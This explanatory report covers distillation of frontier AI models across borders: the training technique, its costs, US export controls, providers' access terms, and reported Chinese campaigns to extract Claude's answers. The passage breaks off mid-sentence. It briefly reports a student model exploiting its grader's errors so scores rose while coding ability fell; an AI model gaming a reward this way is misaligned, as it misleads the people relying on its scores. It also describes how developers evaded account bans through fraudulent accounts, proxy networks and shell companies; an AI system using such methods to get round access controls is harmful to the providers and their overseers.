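# Distillation of frontier AI models across borders, and whether advanced AI should be available worldwide

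## What is distillation, and why do countries quarrel over it?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model to answer much like another. Developers put questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and train a second model, the student, on its answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. The method also works on somebody else's model, with or without the owner's consent, and this has led to a dispute between the United States and China.

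In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers in bulk. That September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chinese officials had told American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

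### What a company sells and what it keeps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer finds the weights through training, which means repeatedly running the model on text and tasks and adjusting the weights toward better results. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of money. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

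Developers therefore have to decide whether to let the weights out. A closed model is one that outsiders can query but whose weights the developer keeps secret; Claude is an example. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits open-weight models with helping research and innovation, and also points out that nobody can take a release back. In February 2026 it put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The split runs partly along national lines. In China, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, major developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have mainly released open-weight models, and so has Mistral in France, while Anthropic and OpenAI built their businesses on closed ones. (OpenAI has since released some open-weight models too.)

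The developer of a closed model sells the model's answers. A person can get them by typing into a chat window. A company that wants to build the model into its own software uses an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page of instructions for programmers, shows a typical request, in which a few lines of code name a Claude model, cap the length of the reply and ask for a summary of a document. The API returns the text and a count of the words and word fragments in the request and the reply, 25 and 150 in this example. A request and its answer make up one exchange, the unit in which both sides of the argument count distillation.

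During distillation, the company keeps control of the model's weights but not of its answers, which a program can request continuously.

### Teacher and student

The answers are worth collecting because they can replace training material that is slow and expensive to produce in other ways. For example, training a model to solve hard mathematics problems requires many examples of such problems solved well. Experts can write these solutions, but a model that already solves such problems can write them much faster.

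The most common use of distillation is legitimate. A company that has trained a large model usually wants to sell a small one too, because many jobs do not need the large one and customers would rather not pay for it. So it has the large model answer many questions and trains the small model on the answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, the small model can run on a device such as a phone, replies faster and costs less to operate, with little loss of performance on the tasks that matter. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, counts distillation as authorized when a company distills its own models or when an open model's license permits it.

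Developers can also distill one company's model into another's. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a second OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, a large existing model from Alibaba, on these examples to improve it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is cost, since a Chinese team can pay once for an expensive query to an American model and then train on the answer as often as it likes.

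A student model does not acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and training it still takes computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, which warns about distillation, acknowledges that the student's quality depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers the developer can obtain and partly on how much computing power is available to train on them.

Unauthorized distillation means distilling a company's model against its terms. (The Forum calls it "adversarial", and Anthropic calls it "illicit distillation" or a "distillation attack".) The training may be identical to that used in authorized distillation. The difference is permission, so an outsider may be unable to tell which kind took place from the finished student model, or even from a single request to the teacher.

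### The limit on chips

Governments care about distillation largely because of hardware. American companies design many of the best chips for training AI, and since 2022 the US government has used that position to slow China down. It has done this through export controls, which are rules that require a license before goods, technology or access to them goes to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. In October 2022, the bureau announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that exporters would need a license to send certain advanced chips to China, or goods for Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted chipmaking equipment so that China could not simply make the chips it could no longer buy.

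The bureau's reasons in 2022 were mainly military. It said China used such chips to develop advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. One official added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was already using its computing power to watch its own citizens. Since then, the AI race has become the main reason. The newest rule, issued on November 16, 2026, is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes the general aim as keeping an American edge in the competition to dominate AI.

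The United States has also loosened some of its controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for exporting the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, and chips of similar or lower performance to China. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a license, but would now judge each application on its merits, subject to conditions. For instance, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States. The presumption of refusal remained for more advanced chips.

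Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but this time Beijing held back because it wants Chinese industry to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting Chinese approval. It also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but then stopped shipping them without saying why. A shortage of American chips in China is thus partly China's own choice, which makes it harder to tell what the US controls alone have achieved.

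A Chinese company can also use chips without taking delivery of them, by renting computing time in a data center in Malaysia and training a model there over the internet. To address this gap, the November 2026 rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users. It also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

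Distillation is another way around export controls, and it does not even require renting the chips used to train the teacher model. Someone in the United States has already paid for that training, and anyone who buys the model's answers gets part of the benefit without repeating the expense. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls because it lets foreign developers use other means to close the gap they are supposed to preserve, and this progress then looks like proof that the controls do not work. The company also argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting advanced chips, because collecting and using answers on a large scale requires them.

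Both points can be true, since cheaper training still isn't free. But they don't show how large the effect is, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that, because it has long supported chip controls and sells one of the models in question.

### The companies' own rules

The other barrier is a private contract. Anyone who uses Claude or OpenAI's models through an API must accept terms that forbid training a competing model.

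Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer who keeps to the terms owns what the model writes. But the customer may not resell the service or use it to build a competing product, which expressly includes training competing AI models, without Anthropic's approval. The terms also prohibit helping anyone else to do these things. Anthropic can suspend a customer's account if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules.

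OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from using model output to develop models that compete with the company's products, except under what the agreement calls a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* separately prohibit "model extraction", meaning attempts to work out a model's inner components through the service.

These are promises between a company and its customers, so a developer that gets a model's answers through a third party may never have agreed to them. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and whether other laws apply to such a case is a separate question from whether anyone broke a contract.

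A Chinese developer is not allowed to become a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it has no plans to train a model on their outputs. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* does not list China, and OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use its API from unlisted places. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China either. Its list of supported regions is part of the contract, so a customer who uses Claude from anywhere else is in breach, whatever the purpose.

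Companies could previously get around Anthropic's rule by opening a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic formally prohibited this in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars service to any organization controlled by a company from an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates. This includes organizations that such companies own more than 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore firm with a Chinese majority owner is therefore treated like a firm in Shanghai.

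Anthropic gave two reasons for the rule. It argued first that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily resist such pressure. Its second reason was that Chinese-owned firms could use Claude to advance their own AI development, including through distillation, and then compete worldwide with American and allied companies. The first reason can apply to firms where the second barely does. A Chinese-owned game maker that wants help with its code presents little risk of distillation, but the rule still excludes it.

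Anthropic updated the policy again, effective November 12, 2026. Eligibility now depends on both location and ownership, and connecting from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Enforcement looked uneven at first. Some users said that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified themselves with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. The policy also bars Russian-controlled organizations from the chat service and the API, including through cloud platforms, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026).

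Such rules may not keep everyone out. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic had stepped up its detection in response. Resellers known as proxy services also pass requests to a model on behalf of users who are not allowed to reach it directly. Restricting access may also help local competitors. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) linked the absence of American products in China to the growth of homegrown models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

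### Two questions

The first question, largely a factual one, is how much of a frontier model's ability a developer can copy by training another model on its answers, and how much such copying matters. If it works well, every sale of access to a foreign competitor gives away some of the advantage that chip controls are meant to protect. The loss is much smaller if the student model, the one trained on those answers, picks up only a few skills and its developer still needs most of the hardware.

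The second question is who should be able to use the most capable systems. It would remain even if distillation were impossible, because governments and companies have other reasons to restrict access, such as the fear that someone will use a model for cyberattacks or give it to an army. Restrictions also affect many people who don't want to train models. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US export-control directive. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check their sales tools and code-management systems for anything that relied on either model.

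## How does one model learn from another's answers?

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). All three worked at Google and had full access to both the teacher and student models, so they could copy more from the teacher than a customer of a closed model can see.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

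$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score and *q* is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, *T*, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a teacher model has to continue the sentence "She poured the coffee into a" and has a vocabulary of only three words:

| Next word | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
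|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| glass | 4 | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| shoe | 0 | 0.2% | 12.2% |

An ordinary training example would contain only the right answer, "cup", and treat "glass" and "shoe" as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities show that a glass is a plausible place for coffee and a shoe is not. Hinton and colleagues made the same point with pictures. A model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The developer raises the temperature because such small probabilities barely affect training at the normal setting.

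The developer then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*, both computed at the same high temperature. The loss is lowest when *p* and *q* match. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. Once they had corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3"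 for images of other digits.

### Learning from text alone

A customer of a closed model usually gets only text, without the probabilities behind it. The model writes this text by picking one token at each step, more or less at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many providers used to return some of the probabilities but have cut back because this information helps outsiders extract a model, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

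Training on that text is ordinary next-token learning, the same exercise by which language models learn from books and web pages. When a developer applies it to a finished model with a set of example answers, it is called supervised fine-tuning. The loss for a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

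The training loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote, given the question and the answer up to that point.

This discards the information about near misses. A developer who asks the coffee question once will probably get "cup" and learn nothing about glasses or shoes. Asking repeatedly would recover the missing information, because the average training loss over many samples equals the loss on the teacher's full probabilities at a temperature of 1. But "shoe" would take about 460 requests on average to appear once. Real answers also run to thousands of tokens and soon diverge from one another, so a developer rarely sees two samples of the same step.

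A developer who holds the teacher's weights can do something else that text alone does not allow. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) gives the loss, which in the notation used here is:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

The history *h* is everything so far, including the student's own earlier text, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at that point. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which a better model's answers may never contain. A weakness is that the teacher scores each token without seeing how the attempt turns out. *SWE-OPD* (2026) found that the method improved coding models with three pairs of teacher and student, even though the training material included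 failed attempts. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, so an open-weight teacher is more useful here than a closed one.

### What a teacher can supply

Most basically, a teacher model writes example answers that show the student how to solve a problem and how to set out the solution. The developer can also filter these answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its model of the same name, describes sampling several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. For coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, each example is a trajectory, the full record of what the model did and what the computer returned. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes the usual procedure: collect tasks, have an expert system solve them, fine-tune the student on the trajectories, and test the result.

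Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are often more useful for training another model than the answer itself. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested this by training a Qwen model from Alibaba on a larger Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The smaller model solved 67.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics test when its training data included the working, and 31.4 percent when it did not. Removing the working did not lower its programming score, presumably because a program already contains the steps of its own solution. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic now return only summaries of their models' reasoning, so customers can collect less of this material.

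A teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. A program can score an answer that is a number or a piece of code, but it cannot judge which of two explanations is more helpful. For such cases, DeepSeek had its earlier V3 model compare pairs of responses. V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order to cancel out any preference for the first one. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train an automatic grader. Unlike copying, grading lets the student improve on its own attempts without having to write like the teacher. But the student can exploit the grader's errors. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

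Finally, a teacher can invent tasks and the tests that check them. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, started from questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A model turned each question into a task with instructions, a working environment, a reference solution and tests. A second model reviewed the tests for common faults. The researchers then ran everything in an isolated software environment and kept only the tasks whose reference solution passed the tests. A developer can use these tasks to train any number of students by reinforcement learning without using the teacher again.

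### What the early copies lacked

In 2023, many people believed that a few thousand answers from ChatGPT were enough to make a free model nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They took base models (models that have had general training on large amounts of text) with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, which users had mostly posted online.

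The imitation models did no better than their base models on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to copy ChatGPT's length, lists and confident tone. About 70 crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70 percent of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but they often missed factual errors.

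Imitation worked much better when it targeted a single task. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before any imitation and 15 after training on general conversations. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a larger base model helped far more than additional ChatGPT data, and concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of on imitation.

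*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published less than two years later, provided the strongest evidence that distillation can transfer difficult skills. DeepSeek first trained R1, a very large reasoning model, with extensive reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Meta Llama families on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces with correct answers. The smaller models received no reinforcement learning of their own.

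On AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American high schoolers, the student model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a single try. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. Even the smallest student model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 percent, about three times as many as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

DeepSeek then asked whether the 32-billion-weight model could have reached the same level without a teacher. It trained the same base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

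| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that it was also more economical for small models. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1, which had to exist before other models could be trained on its answers.

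The ranking does not hold everywhere. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of models on the same mathematics questions with each method. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. In most cases the teacher was a model with 14 billion weights, far weaker than R1, which probably explains much of the disagreement. They suggest that the combination works because distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more frequent.

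### What changed after 2023

R1's students trained on far more text than the ChatGPT imitations did. DeepSeek's samples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. The samples were long worked solutions that DeepSeek had checked, while the imitations trained on everyday conversations. R1's students also started from much better base models. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

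The older findings have held up better than the title *The False Promise* might suggest. About three quarters of DeepSeek's samples were mathematics or code, and DeepSeek tested the students mostly on the same subjects. This is closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than to copying everything a model can do. DeepSeek did not report whether the students gained any general factual knowledge.

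By 2026, developers were distilling whole working sessions. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *Open-SWE-Traces*, collected 207,489 trajectories in which models tried to fix real software problems in nine programming languages. The researchers work at Nvidia, and their teachers were two Chinese open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. (Distillation across borders thus also runs from China to the United States.)

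Their best student was a coding model with 30 billion weights. Training raised the share of problems it fixed from 51.6 to 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in Python software, and from 28.4 to 36.8 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Its stronger teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 80.2 and 55.4 percent, so the student closed roughly a third of the gap, although the teacher's scores may have been measured with a different software setup. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports a similar score of 62.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified for a 32-billion-weight student trained on about 313,000 trajectories from a Qwen coding model.

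A better model is not always a better teacher, however. Yang and colleagues collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four models, all on the same tasks, and trained identical students on them. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest teacher on this test, at 69.4 percent, but its larger student scored 15.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2's student scored higher, at 20.6 percent, although DeepSeek-V3.2 itself scored 39.3 percent.

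The likely reason is that Claude took shortcuts. It finished a task in 3.8 turns on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 took 7.3 and more often looked at the relevant files before changing anything. A student can learn to check files by imitation, but Claude's answers don't show the knowledge that let it skip the check. When the researchers did not train the DeepSeek student to reproduce the checking steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 13.8 percent.

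This result weakens the assumption that the best closed model must be the most valuable one to copy. But Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. A frontier model may be most useful on problems that no other developer's model can solve, and the experiment left those out.

### What a million exchanges cost

The price of a large set of answers can be calculated from the number of tokens and the price per token. A set might contain a million exchanges, with questions of 150 tokens, about as long as a typical mathematics or science problem, and answers of 5,355 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's set. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's best generally available model at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) dates that price to November 9, 2026.

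The questions come to 150 million tokens and cost $1,200. The answers come to 5.355 billion tokens and cost $214,200, for a total of about $215,000. For the previous generation of models, Anthropic charged half price for requests it could process in batches, which would reduce the total to about $108,000. These figures treat all 5,355 tokens per answer as readable text, but the buyer would receive much of a reasoning model's working only as a summary.

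DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The purchased answers would cost almost three quarters of that. But DeepSeek's figure covers only reinforcement learning and data preparation, not training the base model, which is the most expensive part of a large training run. If a complete frontier run cost $100 million, to take a round number for illustration, the million answers would cost about 0.2 percent of that.

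The buyer saves less than the other 99.8 percent, because a student also needs a base model, which the answers do not replace. They replace some of the work that comes afterward, such as writing solutions, finding out which training methods work, and running the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher's skill. Owning the teacher is cheaper still. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on computing to create its training samples, while the same number of tokens would cost about $172,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price.

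The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer has obtained, which matters when interpreting the volumes Anthropic has reported for Claude. A mathematics problem takes one exchange. In the trajectories Ahmad and colleagues collected, a software task took between 58 and 131 turns on average, depending on the setup, and each turn is an exchange. A million exchanges might therefore contain a million worked solutions or fewer than 8,000 software tasks. The turns were also short, at roughly 230 to 310 tokens. The output for a million of them would cost only about $9,000 to $13,000, though there would also be a charge for sending the record of the task so far with each request.

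### What the student still needs

The base model limits what a student can learn from its teacher. Among R1's students, the smallest did far worse on AIME than the one with 32 billion weights. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a student with 8 billion weights scored 10.5 percent after training on DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories, while one with 32 billion scored 20.6 percent. Other factors matter too. R1's largest student, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

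A developer in China can download a good base model for free, so the need for one is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. But building a frontier model by distillation still requires a base model that is nearly as good, and the open-weight models used in these experiments are much smaller.

Fine-tuning a small student takes little hardware. *SWE-Next* trained models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights on eight Nvidia A100 chips, fewer than many university laboratories have. Reinforcement learning takes far more. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, and the same chips for about 80 more hours to train R1. Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, lacked the computing resources to combine distillation with reinforcement learning on any model above 3 billion weights.

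A student that only imitates is also roughly limited to its teacher's level, as Gudibande and colleagues pointed out. Reinforcement learning can take a student past that limit because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

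## What do Anthropic and US agencies say was done to Claude?

The first public complaint concerned OpenAI's models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and later that month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation behind DeepSeek's models. Fortune (2025) noted that Sacks did not describe OpenAI's evidence, so outsiders could only argue about whether the claim was plausible. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a University of Virginia paper, judged it likely that DeepSeek had distilled a model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the methods were widely available and the alternative was to pay people to judge answers. In February 2026, OpenAI warned US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to replicate models from OpenAI and other American companies, according to Reuters'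 *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026).

### From 16 million exchanges to 28.8 million

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

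MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot also collected answers about data analysis and images, and material for teaching a model to operate a computer. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but in some requests it had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, a job it had given to its own V3 model when it trained R1. In others, it asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

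The three companies reached Claude through proxy services with large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded to the allegations.

In an April 23 memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

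Anthropic next accused Alibaba, a much larger company than the other three, in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day and 1,150 per account.

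The campaign mainly targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks that take many steps), according to Eastland in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*. Anthropic also told the senators that Alibaba had defied the Kratsios memo. According to the dates in the letter, the campaign began a day before the memo, though nearly all of it came afterward.

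In a July 22 post, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to build Kimi K3, which had come out six days earlier. "We have information," he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reported that he did not explain where the information came from and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment.

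### Two accounts in one week

In September the US government and Anthropic each published a longer account, two days apart. The government's came first, on September 8. It was a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. For individual companies they give only rough quantities, such as billions of tokens for Z.AI, and mostly list the American models each one used and the skills it sought.

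The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it. But a company can collect a great deal of material without depending on it.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they do not say that it ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that "likely" is cautious wording in an otherwise specific document.

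Anthropic's account followed on September 10 as part of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its long review of how criminals, spies and others had misused Claude. The review describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Five of them also appear in the government's advisory, including Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China. Most of the campaigns targeted Opus, the range of Claude models below Fable, and several sought its reasoning traces.

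The table brings together the figures Anthropic has given.

| Made known by Anthropic | Company | Exchanges | Period counted | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, images |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | Coding, tool use |
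| June 2026 (letter) | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces, answers for Kimi customers |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Reasoning traces, answers for DeepSeek customers |
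| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Reasoning traces, grading and filtering of training data |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | New answers to recorded customer sessions, grading |
| September 2026 | SenseTime | not given | not given | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| September 2026 | MiniMax | not given | not given | Exchanges passing through its own proxy service |

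The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges were a twelfth of Alibaba's total, but they took place in two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's daily average.

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would double-count some of the traffic. The letter's 28.8 million includes everything Anthropic had counted up to June 5. The later total is at least 122 million higher, either because of traffic in the following eight weeks or because Anthropic found earlier traffic that it had missed when it wrote the letter. Anthropic does not say which. If the whole increase came after June 5, Alibaba's average rate more than tripled to about 2.2 million a day, which is compatible with the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

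Not every exchange is new training material. Ahmad and colleagues' software tasks took 58 to 131 exchanges on average, and at that rate 151 million exchanges would represent only about 1.2 to 2.6 million tasks. Anthropic says that most of the Zhipu exchanges it counted over ten days in June went into cleaning up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected.

Two of the seven companies obtained exchanges in other ways. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from proxy services that pass people's requests to Claude and keep a copy. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax runs it to collect the exchanges. That is plausible, but a reseller could also offer only American models for an ordinary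 commercial reason, which is that its customers cannot buy them directly.

### Customers who asked Kimi and got Claude

Anthropic's September account also contained a new kind of accusation. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave it realistic questions that it would otherwise have had to invent.

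Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar, but picked out people who were using its models through other organizations' coding programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests to Opus. Anthropic does not say how many requests were forwarded.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, but recorded the sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. It offered one model, MiMo-V2-Pro, in a free trial, which it then extended. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began as the trial was ending, and Anthropic raises the possibility that Xiaomi planned the offer to gather sessions from developers abroad. The timing fits that explanation, but free trials are common.

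These practices exposed a good deal of private material. Anthropic's examples include:

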